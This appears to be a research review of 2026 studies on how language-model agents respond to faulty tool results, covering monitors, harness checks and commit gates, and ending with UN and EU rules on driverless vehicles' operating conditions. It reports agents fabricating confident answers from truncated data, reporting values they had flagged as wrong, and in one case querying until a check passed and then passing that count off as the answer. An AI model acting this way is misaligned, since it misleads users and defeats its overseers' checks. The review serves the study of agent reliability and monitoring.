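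Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked correctly (last row), so the 58.8% reporting rate for wrong values probably includes some reports that the wrong value did not prompt. If such reports are equally common whether or not the value is wrong, they would account for 26.8% of the trials with wrong values. The fault itself would have prompted a report in (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the rest, so by this estimate the agents missed more than half of the wrong values. The same correction lowers the rate for loud faults only from 91% to 88%.

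Some of the 26.8% may not be false alarms, because an agent may have been commenting on a real difficulty elsewhere in the task. Kraishan excluded only those fault-free trials in which the examined call itself returned a genuine error, such as a failed login. The language model that coded the trials also made some mistakes. Still, the high baseline makes an agent's complaints an unreliable sign of a wrong result. If one tool result in 100 were silently wrong and agents behaved as in this experiment, only about 2% of their complaints about apparently successful calls would concern a wrong value.

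Kraishan also measured recovery by comparing the environment's final state with its state after a fault-free run by the same model. Runs with a wrong value matched 60.4% of the time, almost as often as two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3%). However, this comparison can miss errors in what the agent tells the user. The fault changed only what the agent read, so if the agent then told the user a false balance, the environment's final state would not show it. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which modelled its faults on real incidents, also found errors that task checks missed. Corrupted values spread in about a fifth of the runs in which the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of the runs where they spread still passed as completed tasks.

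### Why asking agents to check did not help

In 480 of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan told both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The agents noticed 59.6% of the wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Kraishan suggests that the warning in *Tools Fail* worked because the models in that study judged one result on request, while the Haiku agents had to spot the error while carrying out a plan.

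Another likely reason is that an agent can check a result against its expectations only if it has some. A fuel level greater than the tank's capacity is plainly wrong, but a share price that is 30% too high may look normal to an agent that has seen no other price.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents a calculator that was wrong 15% of the time. On school-level word problems, five open models used the wrong result in 11% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether they had used it. On chemistry questions with awkward decimal numbers, the same models used it in 63%. The calculator's errors differed between the two tasks, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. When a database returned a wrong molecular energy, which a model cannot work out without a tool, the models used it in 97% of cases. They repeated the faulty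 lookup in only 2 of 718 cases.

### Confident answers from incomplete data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, looked at the agents' final answers instead of their reactions. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each of which had an alternative route to the answer. The researchers injected nine types of fault, six of which persisted however often the agent repeated the call. A separate model compared each final answer with the truth and sorted it into one of three groups:

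- **Correct**, including answers reached by a workaround.
- **Fabricated**, meaning that the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.
- **Honest failure**, meaning that the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

These are the outcomes of the 2,100 runs with faults:

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
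| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |

A model that succeeds more often may still fabricate answers in a larger share of its failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct far more often than the smaller Llama model, but about half of its failures were fabrications, compared with a third of the Llama model's. The paper gives no fabrication rate for runs without faults, so some of these wrong answers might have occurred even without the faults.

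The type of fault mattered more than the model. Truncated data led to fabrication in 38% of runs, the highest rate of any fault. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15% of runs and admitted failure in 78%. The 38% figure probably understates the risk of fabrication when data is missing, because in many of the truncation runs the fault never occurred or had no effect. If all the fabrications came from runs where data was actually missing, the rate in those runs would be about 56%.

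In one run, an agent was asked to report total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the total "across all rows". Its arithmetic was right and every number came from the tool, so "fabrication" is a slightly misleading word for treating half of the table as the whole.

Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives them, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on them. They contrast this with the possibility that agents fabricate under pressure after repeated failed attempts. In 91% of the runs with truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7% of runs.

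The retry figures alone are weak evidence, since a truncated result does not fail visibly and gives an agent no reason to retry. A more direct experiment changed only what the tool returned for the same faulty call in the same task, and this affected how often agents fabricated. They did so in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 20% when it returned an empty result and 16% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable.

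Instructing agents to report missing data and never invent values lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not help when data was truncated; the rate in those cases went from 38% to 40%. An agent that mistakes a truncated table for the whole table detects no missing data, so it has no reason to apply the instruction.

### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues also built the Monitor, a system that supervises the agent's steps and checks its final answer. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any the agents use. Once an error has appeared, the Monitor reviews every step and can send the agent a correction, such as telling it to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. When the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in any tool result and recalculates simple totals. The language model then judges only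 whether the answer addresses the question. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

Code does most of the final check because an earlier version, which asked the language model whether the answer was fabricated, often rejected correct answers. Of that version's 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

The Monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. The two Llama models gained most, so some of the improvement in correct answers probably came from the stronger model's advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the Monitor, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

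The Monitor helped least with truncated data, the fault that caused the most fabrication, where the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The Monitor reviews individual steps only after an error, and it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. A total of $32,000 also passes the final check's recalculation because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

### Whether reasoning helps

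The two experiments seem to disagree about reasoning. In Kraishan's 450 matched pairs of trials, reasoning models treated the fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. Kaynar and colleagues reran their four agents without written reasoning, and fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. With truncated data, it rose from 38% to 52%. But the experiments differ in several ways:

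| | Kraishan | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a reasoning and an ordinary version | Llama 3.1 (two sizes), DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Comparison | Reasoning model or mode against its ordinary sibling | The same agent with and without written reasoning |
| Tasks | Requests that change a simulated environment | Questions about files, databases and web data |
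| Faults | Three loud and one silent, each affecting one call | Nine types, most of them persistent |
| Measure | Whether the agent's next words treat the result as a problem | Whether the final answer is correct, fabricated or honest about failure |

Kraishan told all the agents to work step by step, so even the ordinary models could reason in their visible text. Kraishan therefore compared some reasoning with more, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared some with none. Both results would follow if a little written reasoning helps an agent question its data but a longer deliberation phase doesn't help further.

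The measures also reward different behaviour. In Kraishan's scoring, an agent that notices an error but doesn't mention it counts as having missed it. Adeniji and colleagues found that models often replace a wrong calculator result with the right value without commenting or calling the calculator again. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 57% of the cases where the researchers could tell. If reasoning models correct errors silently more often than ordinary ones, Kraishan's experiment would underestimate how many errors they notice. Most of the faults in the experiment were also loud, and Kraishan reports no separate comparison for the silent one.

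In both experiments, reasoning made little difference to success. Kraishan found no clear difference in recovery between reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts. In the other experiment, agents gave correct answers in 45.6% of runs with reasoning and 45.5% without it, so reasoning mainly turned fabrications into honest failures. The evidence supports letting an agent write out its reasoning before it acts, but not choosing a reasoning model on the assumption that it will notice more faults.

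### Stale and contradictory data

A tool can also return data that are complete and well formed but out of date. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested five agents on 120 scenarios, 80 of which involved accidental faults. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash (in two different harnesses), DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 mini. They handled 92% of the scenarios with timeouts, error messages and similar faults correctly. The rates were much lower when the data themselves were faulty:

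| Fault in the data | What the agent had to do | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Out of date | Point out that the data may not be current | 50% |
| Two tools disagree | Mention the conflict | 52% |
| Answer to a different question | Notice the mismatch | 46% |
| Empty result without an error | Treat the data as missing | 42% |

In one scenario, a user asked for the most recent figure for India's population, and the tool returned the 2011 census count of 1.21 billion, along with the year. Three of the five agents presented the figure as current, while the other two gave a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion. The agents could have detected the fault from the response alone, so a lack of information does not explain the failure. Nor does it explain failures with contradictory results, where the agent had both values.

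Simple repairs helped more with loud faults, such as timeouts, than with most faults in the data. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to the Llama agent, it passed all ten timeout scenarios instead of three. Retries didn't help with stale data, where its score went from four out of ten to three, because asking again returns the same old figure. Repairs did help with empty results. The agent passed one of those scenarios without repairs, four with a repair based on the data format each tool should use, and seven with all the repairs combined. With ten scenarios per fault, differences of one or two mean little, but the gap between loud faults and faulty data appeared in all five agents.

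### Recovering after a fault

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, examined recovery with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks, many of which can be completed by more than one route. A tool could return an error message or wrong data, either once or every time. The agent had to retry, switch to another tool or, if no route remained, stop and explain why. The researchers tested nine models with a standard prompt and with a longer one that warned of tool failures. These are the shares of tasks that three of the models completed when the fault affected only the first call to a tool:

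| Model | No fault | Error message, standard prompt | Error message, warning | Wrong data, standard prompt | Wrong data, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 76% | 6% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 65% | 7% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 68% | 71% | 12% | 26% |

With the warning, the nine models recovered from 81% of these faults when they received an error message, but from only 28% when they received wrong data. Repeating the call once would have been enough to recover in both cases.

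The warning helped here even though Kraishan's instruction to check had not. It was more specific, telling agents to look for missing fields, unreasonable values and wrong types, and to stop if no tool could do the job. The faults were also easier to spot, because Zhu and colleagues required every wrong result to be detectable by common sense, such as a negative price or a count of ten beside an empty list. Kraishan set no such requirement. Clear instructions can therefore help agents find visible contradictions, but they give agents no way to test a value that looks normal.

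A model that notices a fault may also fail to act on it. In one ToolMaze run, a model recognized that a result was corrupted and called the next tool anyway. Models often respond wrongly even to error messages. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested six open models on temporary errors that a retry would fix, and five of them repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers repeated the error in a new user message with advice on what to do, success on ToolMaze's error-message faults rose by 14 points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones. Success on Kraishan's 24 tasks did not measurably improve.

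### What is known about stronger models

Kraishan and Kaynar et al. mostly tested small or older models, so their exact rates may not apply to the best current ones. ToolMaze suggests that general ability improves faster than recovery. Among its six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an increase of 18 percentage points in success on fault-free tasks but only five points in recovery. Six models from different developers are limited evidence for such a trend. GPT-5.5 completed 70% of the tasks when there were no faults and an average of 31% when there were, or 44% with the warning.

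Stronger models do well when they can work out the right answer themselves. When given word problems and a faulty calculator, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 used the wrong result in only 9% and 11% of decidable cases, respectively. But some open models did at least as well on that task, and Adeniji and colleagues did not test the Claude models on the chemistry questions.

Stronger models lose nearly all their advantage when a tool's wrong response contains no clue to the error. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked agents to count catalogue records that met several conditions, using a service that could, for example, silently ignore one of them. Three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 70% of these runs, compared with 74% for seven open models. None of these experiments tested agents built on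 GPT-6 or Gemini 4. A more capable model might think to test the service with further queries, but it could not discover an error like this just by studying the count more carefully.

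## Checks on tool results made outside the model

A wrong count can look just like a right one, and models often report a number even when they detect that it may be wrong. Dip and colleagues therefore moved both the test of a count and the decision whether to report it into the harness that runs the agent's tool calls. Their system, SilentGuard, tests a count by sending further queries to the same service and withholds the count if it fails the test.

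### Silent failures in public services

To find out how common such faults are, Dip and colleagues sent plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, including databases of genes, proteins and scientific papers. Eleven services answered at least one mistake with a success code and a misleading result:

- Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered query. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 records when the correct count was 4,225.
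- Three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a malformed date.
- Six returned fewer records per page than requested, without an error.

The other four rejected the mistakes they received with an error message.

Commercial services behave similarly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched one service for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The search returned 28,417 people when they used the code "vp" and none when they used "vice_president". When they wrote the range as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range.

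Across 27 vendors, whether an invalid request produced an error depended on how the service published its rules. When the permitted values were in a machine-readable schema, all 111 invalid requests produced an error. When only a written description mentioned them, 44 of 61 failed silently. An intermediary that checked requests against the schemas raised 110 of the 111 errors, so almost none came from the vendors' own software. Adding the permitted values to the schema appears to be an easy remedy. One parameter's description gave only one example of its permitted values, and all 88 calls that language models made with it failed silently. After Li and colleagues listed the values in the schema, none of 89 calls did. For two other parameters, whose descriptions already listed all the values, only 9 of 178 calls failed without any change to the schema.

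### The count identity

Users of a service usually cannot change its schema, but they can test its answers. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 human samples, 45 of them from the liver, and an agent requests the number of human liver samples. SilentGuard also requests the number of human samples not from the liver and the total number of human samples. A correct service returns 45, 75 and 120, and 45 + 75 = 120. A service that ignores the tissue filter returns 120 for all three, so the first two counts add up to 240 instead of the reported total of 120, which reveals the fault.

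In general, if *N* is the count a service returns and *A* and *B* are conditions,

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

The harness can check this identity without having the right answer. The check also catches other faults, such as a service that caps every count at 5 and returns 5 + 5 against a total of 5, or one that adds one to every count and returns 46 + 76 = 122 against a total of 121. SilentGuard repeats the check for each condition because the service might have ignored "human" instead of "liver", so a question with three conditions needs six extra queries. Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor also recalculates totals in code, but only from data the agent has already received.

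When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones, as in the earlier car example. The identity largely avoids this problem because a correct service always satisfies it if two assumptions hold. The first is that every record either meets a condition or does not. If five samples have no recorded tissue, a database may leave them out of both counts, so 45 + 70 = 115 falls five short of the total and raises a false alarm. The second is that the data stay the same between queries. Li and colleagues saw one live count drop from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 within two calls. Dip and colleagues had no false alarms in 25 live queries, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 11%.

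SilentGuard also uses other exact checks, such as whether every record in a list meets the filter, whether a request uses only parameters that the service documents, and whether changing a filter's value changes the count. The last check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the survey. Where no exact check exists, SilentGuard uses patterns learned from normal responses, such as prices always being positive.

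When a result fails a check, the harness repeats the call once. If the second result also fails and the check is exact, the harness removes the value and instructs the agent not to guess. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check. If the agent twice submits any other number, the harness returns the answer that the count cannot be determined. If the check is learned, and so may itself be wrong, the harness leaves the value visible after the second failure and adds a warning.

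### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues compared ways of acting on a check with 36 counting questions about a catalogue of 400 synthetic records. Seven open models answered each question with a working service and with six kinds of silent fault that persisted however often the agent asked. In some versions another language model judged whether each result was trustworthy. These are the averages for the seven models:

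| What the harness did | Wrong answers, faulty service | Correct answers, working service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Passed on advice from a judge without the check's results | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Blocked what that judge rejected | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Passed on advice from a judge with the check's results | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Blocked what that judge rejected | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Warned the agent when the check failed | 70.1% | 86.3% |
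| Warned the agent and allowed it to abstain | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 84.9% |

About 70% of answers were still wrong with a judge that lacked the extra queries, even when the harness blocked what it rejected, because nothing in the response distinguished a wrong count from a right one. The judge therefore needs evidence from outside the response, but that evidence alone changed little. With the check's results, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a faulty service, but agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

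The agents had registered the problem, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Other experiments also found that agents can notice errors without acting on them. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), which tested 14 models, agents sometimes stated the correct answer in their reasoning and then gave the user the corrupted one. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that command-line agents fixed only 49% of the errors that their own checks had correctly exposed.

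When agents received a warning, a short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. Without the warning, the same instruction left 73.3% of answers wrong, so agents needed both. Even with both, the share of wrong answers ranged from zero in one model to 59% in another. With SilentGuard, it did not exceed 4% in any model.

Removing a count that fails the check matters as well as refusing to accept it. When the harness accepted only counts that passed but left failed ones visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. For about half of the wrong answers, the agent had sent other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count as the answer to the original question.

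Tests of three GPT-5.6 models show that more capable models still need enforcement. With warnings, 11% of one model's answers were still wrong, as were 54% and 63% of the other two's. When Dip and colleagues told the models to run the check themselves, wrong answers averaged 4.5%, but correct answers with a working service fell from 92% to 20%, apparently because the models declined to answer most questions. With SilentGuard, the models gave wrong answers in 0.5% of the faulty runs and correct answers in 98% of the fault-free runs.

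### Fewer answers, fewer errors

SilentGuard avoids errors mainly by abstaining. With a faulty service, the seven open models gave no count in 95.8% of runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. How much a user loses therefore depends on how often faults occur. Dip and colleagues combined the results for working and faulty services to estimate the effect at a 25% fault rate. SilentGuard would answer 67% of the tasks, with 3.3% of those answers wrong. An unguarded agent would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong.

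Per 1,000 tasks, an unguarded agent would give about 680 correct answers and 220 wrong ones, while an agent with SilentGuard would give about 645 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. The guard thus loses about 35 correct answers but prevents about 200 wrong ones, which is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does very little harm.

These figures apply to faults that break the count identity, but some faults preserve it. For example, if a service treats "liver" as also matching "liver tumour", it may return 60 samples for "liver" and 60 for "not liver". The sum is still 120, so the wrong count passes. After finalising SilentGuard, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that the check could not detect.

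Repairing a count automatically is riskier than withholding it. One version of the harness recalculated a failed count by another method and released the new value if it passed a check. This version answered 57% of questions correctly on the original faults, but on the new faults it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified. A user could not have distinguished these from correct counts.

Agents can recover when a check identifies a mistake they can fix. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real services with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The simple check for undocumented parameters worked just as well on its own, because it rejected the wrong name and the agent could rewrite the request. When the documentation instead gave the wrong date format for a valid filter, that check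 left every answer wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers to 20%, but only 3% of answers were correct.

The checks also cannot detect a request that fails to match the user's question. Li and colleagues asked models to find certified pre-owned cars through a service whose description listed only "used" and "new". In all 23 calls, the models searched for used cars. The service answered that query correctly, so the count identity would hold.

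### Results without an exact property

Many tool results have no exact property to test. A patient's blood type, for example, does not have to match a total. In the documentation of 13 public services, Dip and colleagues found an exact check for all 43 search or list operations but only 5 of 16 single-record lookups.

Operations that change data need a different check, such as reading the record back afterwards. This would help in MedAgentBench, a test that uses simulated patient records. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that MedAgentBench returns the message "executed successfully" for each change the agent tries to make, although no code makes the change. SilentGuard's design includes a read-back check, but Dip and colleagues did not test it. Even a correct rule can catch a fault only if a query triggers that fault. When Bellibatlu and colleagues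 tested their own checker by inserting defects into tools, it missed 33 of them. For 29 of those, a rule covered the defect but none of the checker's test calls triggered it.

*Outcome Monitors* instead uses software that learns regularities from normal tool responses, such as which fields are always present, which numbers are always positive and which date comes first. When a later result breaks one of these patterns, the monitor attaches a warning and a list of other tools the agent could use, but the agent decides what to do. On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%.

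The list of tools seems to account for this gain. A warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. This helps explain why warnings helped so little in the counting tasks, where an agent that distrusted a count usually had no other way to get it. When Dip and colleagues added the names of recovery tools to their warning, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%.

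Learned properties miss faults that produce ordinary values. In the counting tasks, Outcome Monitors raised an alarm in 3.5% of the faulty runs and 6.2% of the fault-free ones, so its alarms were no help in detecting these faults. A tool that returns a count of 120 instead of 45 raises no alarm if both are normal values. In another test, which used faults modelled on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the learned properties, it detected 83% of the faults in structured values but only 22% of those inside plausible text.

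### When another query adds information

The simplest check is to repeat the tool call. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent every call twice and kept the second result. When ToolMaze faults affected only the first call, agents completed 60.4% of the tasks with this method, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. In the counting tasks, where the fault persisted, 74.4% of answers were wrong, the same as with no check. Repeating every call can also book a flight or make a payment twice.

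*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested how the data an agent receives on a second attempt affects its success. After agents had seen corrupted data in 24 tasks, the researchers let them start again, twice per task. All 48 new attempts succeeded with clean data, and all 48 failed when the new data were corrupted too. Telling the agent to review its first answer made almost no difference: 47 attempts succeeded with clean data and none with corrupted data.

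A further query adds information only if a faulty service and a working one would respond to it differently. Repeating the liver query gives 45 twice from the working service and 120 twice from the faulty one, so each service is consistent with itself. Asking for the samples that are not from the liver gives 75 from the working service and 120 from the faulty one, which is how SilentGuard can get new information from the same service. This method fails when a service's wrong answers always agree with one another. Dip and colleagues built such a service, and their check caught only 2.8% of its false counts. *Relational Response Fields* (2026) proves a similar result for language models. An error that stays coherent across related questions passes every consistency test, so detecting it requires a source outside the system.

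Choosing a separate source matters more than choosing a separate model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested a gate that allows an agent to change data only if two checks by language models both approve. The first check always read a source that shared its underlying data with the agent's. The researchers varied the model and the source of the second check and measured how many unsafe actions the gate approved:

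| Second check | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Two different models that read the same outdated record can both approve the same mistake. When the shared data were out of date, using an independent source cut the approval rate for two different models from 81.7% to 7.3%. When every source was out of date, the rate with the independent source was still 41.4%. A second source helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the first, as with a camera and a radar.

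Checking an answer against an independent source helps only if the model can use that source. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with questions about financial tables, which their small models handled poorly. One model rejected every answer. The other approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one, so the independent source did not help.

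Even correct evidence can go out of date before the agent acts on it. In 36 trials with a real database, another program changed the data between the last check and the agent's action. Every gate that relied only on approval from language models let through the same 12 unsafe changes, and a gate that checked some of the conditions in code as a separate step beforehand let through 16. A gate that checked all the conditions in the same database transaction as the change let through none. This last method works only when the database contains all the information needed to determine whether the action is safe.

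## What approval rules for driverless vehicles say about permitted conditions

In much of the world, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. A government authority examines the design, tests examples and issues a certificate that covers every vehicle of that type. For a driverless vehicle, the certificate holds only within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the system was designed. The rules must therefore specify who writes those conditions down, whether the vehicle must recognise them and what evidence of this the authority needs.

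### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted two closely matching texts on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that issue type approvals or accept those issued by other countries. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July and gave them six months to do so. Until the regulation takes effect, it is formally a draft. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate, saying it should enter into force within about a month. The GTR by itself places no duty on manufacturers. Each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all, part or none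 of it, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the two texts told WP.29 that they rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, its safety case and monitoring after the vehicle is on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A guidance document will explain how to interpret the rules without adding obligations. It is still a draft, and WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

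### How a manufacturer states the conditions

The manufacturer writes its own description of the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). Under the draft global technical regulation (GTR), this description must cover geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

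*ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that the draft guidance on paragraph 7.3.1.3 of Regulation 185 refers to "attributes and their respective values" and to dependencies between them. For example, the attribute "rainfall" might have permitted values of 0 to 5 millimetres per hour, and the top speed might drop from 80 to 50 km/h above 2 millimetres per hour. The vehicle would then have to measure how hard it is raining, not just detect rain, to determine its permitted speed.

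Neither text prescribes a common vocabulary for these descriptions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group listed an ODD taxonomy among the topics that the original versions do not address. One manufacturer could therefore exclude "dense fog" while another excludes visibility below 100 metres. A tester can check the 100-metre limit with an instrument, but has to ask the first manufacturer how it defines dense fog.

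### The duty to recognise the limits

The most explicit duty is in an older EU rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. Point 3.1 of its Annex II reads: "The ADS shall recognise its ODD conditions and boundaries of the ODD." ADS stands for automated driving system. The points that follow divide this into several abilities:

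- determining whether the conditions for switching on are met (3.1.1)
- detecting and responding when a condition is not or no longer fulfilled (3.1.2)
- anticipating exits from the ODD (3.1.3)
- stopping the vehicle safely when it reaches a boundary, and warning any operator (3.1.5).

Point 3.1.4.1 lists conditions that the system must recognise, including rain, snow, fog, mist, time of day, light intensity, lane markings and the type of road. Airborne dust, one of the conditions in the Tesla investigation, is not on the list, and glare is covered only if it counts as light intensity. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the regulation's definition of critical scenarios mentions low sun that dazzles cameras.

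The manufacturer sets the limits, and point 3 contains no minimum standard for detecting them, such as how accurately a vehicle must estimate visibility or how soon it must detect a change.

The duty to anticipate ODD exits matters because stopping takes time. Under point 5.1, the vehicle should aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 60 km/h, a stop at that rate takes about four seconds and 35 metres. A vehicle that reacts only inside a fog bank therefore travels at least 35 metres outside its ODD, even if its monitor detects the fog instantly.

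In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed rules for automated parking, with a top speed of 30 km/h. Under point 6.2 of the new Annex V, a car that only appears to leave its operational design domain, for instance because of a brief positioning error, may continue as soon as it has confirmed that it is still inside. This avoids needless stops, and a car at parking speed does not travel far while it waits for confirmation, whereas a car at 100 km/h would cover 28 metres every second.

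Under the new UN rules, leaving the operational design domain (ODD) is one of several reasons for a vehicle to go to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. A UK discussion paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists the other reasons as collisions, faults, termination by a remote operator and a failed handover to a person.

Some systems can first ask a "fallback user" in the vehicle to take over. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed an addition to paragraph 4.1.6.2 of the GTR that would require these vehicles to stop by themselves when too little time remains for a safe handover. The proposal addresses the same problem that late alerts cause in Tesla's cars.

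### Faults and bad weather as separate problems

Engineers distinguish a broken sensor from a working sensor in fog, and separate standards cover the two. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with the performance limits of a system that works as designed. The EU regulation likewise separates "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without a system fault, such as missed detections, fog, rain and sunlight.

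For malfunctions, point 4.1.1 of Annex II requires the system to "self-diagnose faults and failures". Under point 4.1.2, it must also evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. It may keep driving after a fault that does not significantly affect performance, but must stop safely if it can no longer drive. It must signal a major failure "immediately upon detection" to the people on board, any operator and other road users. A slow monitor could meet that deadline, since the time is counted only from when the monitor detects the failure.

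The requirement to evaluate the whole driving task could help with silent faults that pass electronic self-tests, such as the slightly misaligned camera described earlier. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the method.

After a safety stop, the vehicle may move again once an operator or self-checks have confirmed that the cause is gone (point 5.3). A self-check that relies on the impaired sensor could confirm this too early. A remote operator is a more independent check, but less so if they see the road only through the vehicle's own cameras.

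### What the safety case has to show

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives a worked example of the argument for ODD exits, using automated trucks that drive between hubs. It treats such exits as inevitable on open roads, so its top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three claims support this: the truck determines the value of each condition correctly, recognises from those values that it has left the ODD, and then carries out a safe stop.

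Suppose the ODD requires 150 metres of visibility and fog has reduced it to 80. A truck that measures 80 metres compares the two numbers and stops. If glare or a dirty lens makes it measure 200 metres, the truck drives on, even though the comparison and the stopping function both work correctly. Software tests can easily provide evidence for the second and third claims, that the truck compares the numbers correctly and that it stops when it should. The first claim, that the measurement is accurate, needs tests in real fog against an independent instrument. Most of the car and aircraft failures described earlier would make this first claim false.

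This form of argument also depends on the system estimating each condition separately. End-to-end driving systems use one AI model for everything from perception to decisions, and may contain no visibility estimate that an assessor could compare with an instrument's reading. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether such systems need requirements of their own, citing how opaque their decisions are and how hard it is to find the cause of an accident.

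### Where the authority tests and where it reads

A third rule, UN Regulation 157, has applied since 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The driver must take over when the system asks. The three sets of rules divide testing and description differently:

| Rules | What the authority tests | What the manufacturer describes |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Behaviour inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD, if the assessor selects such tests | The ODD, and the argument that the vehicle leaves it safely |
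| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Any performance requirement, including recognition of fog, if the authority chooses to | The ODD, and the design provisions for conditions beyond it |
| UN Regulation 157 | The distance at which the sensors detect another road user | How the system detects and compensates for weather that shortens this distance |

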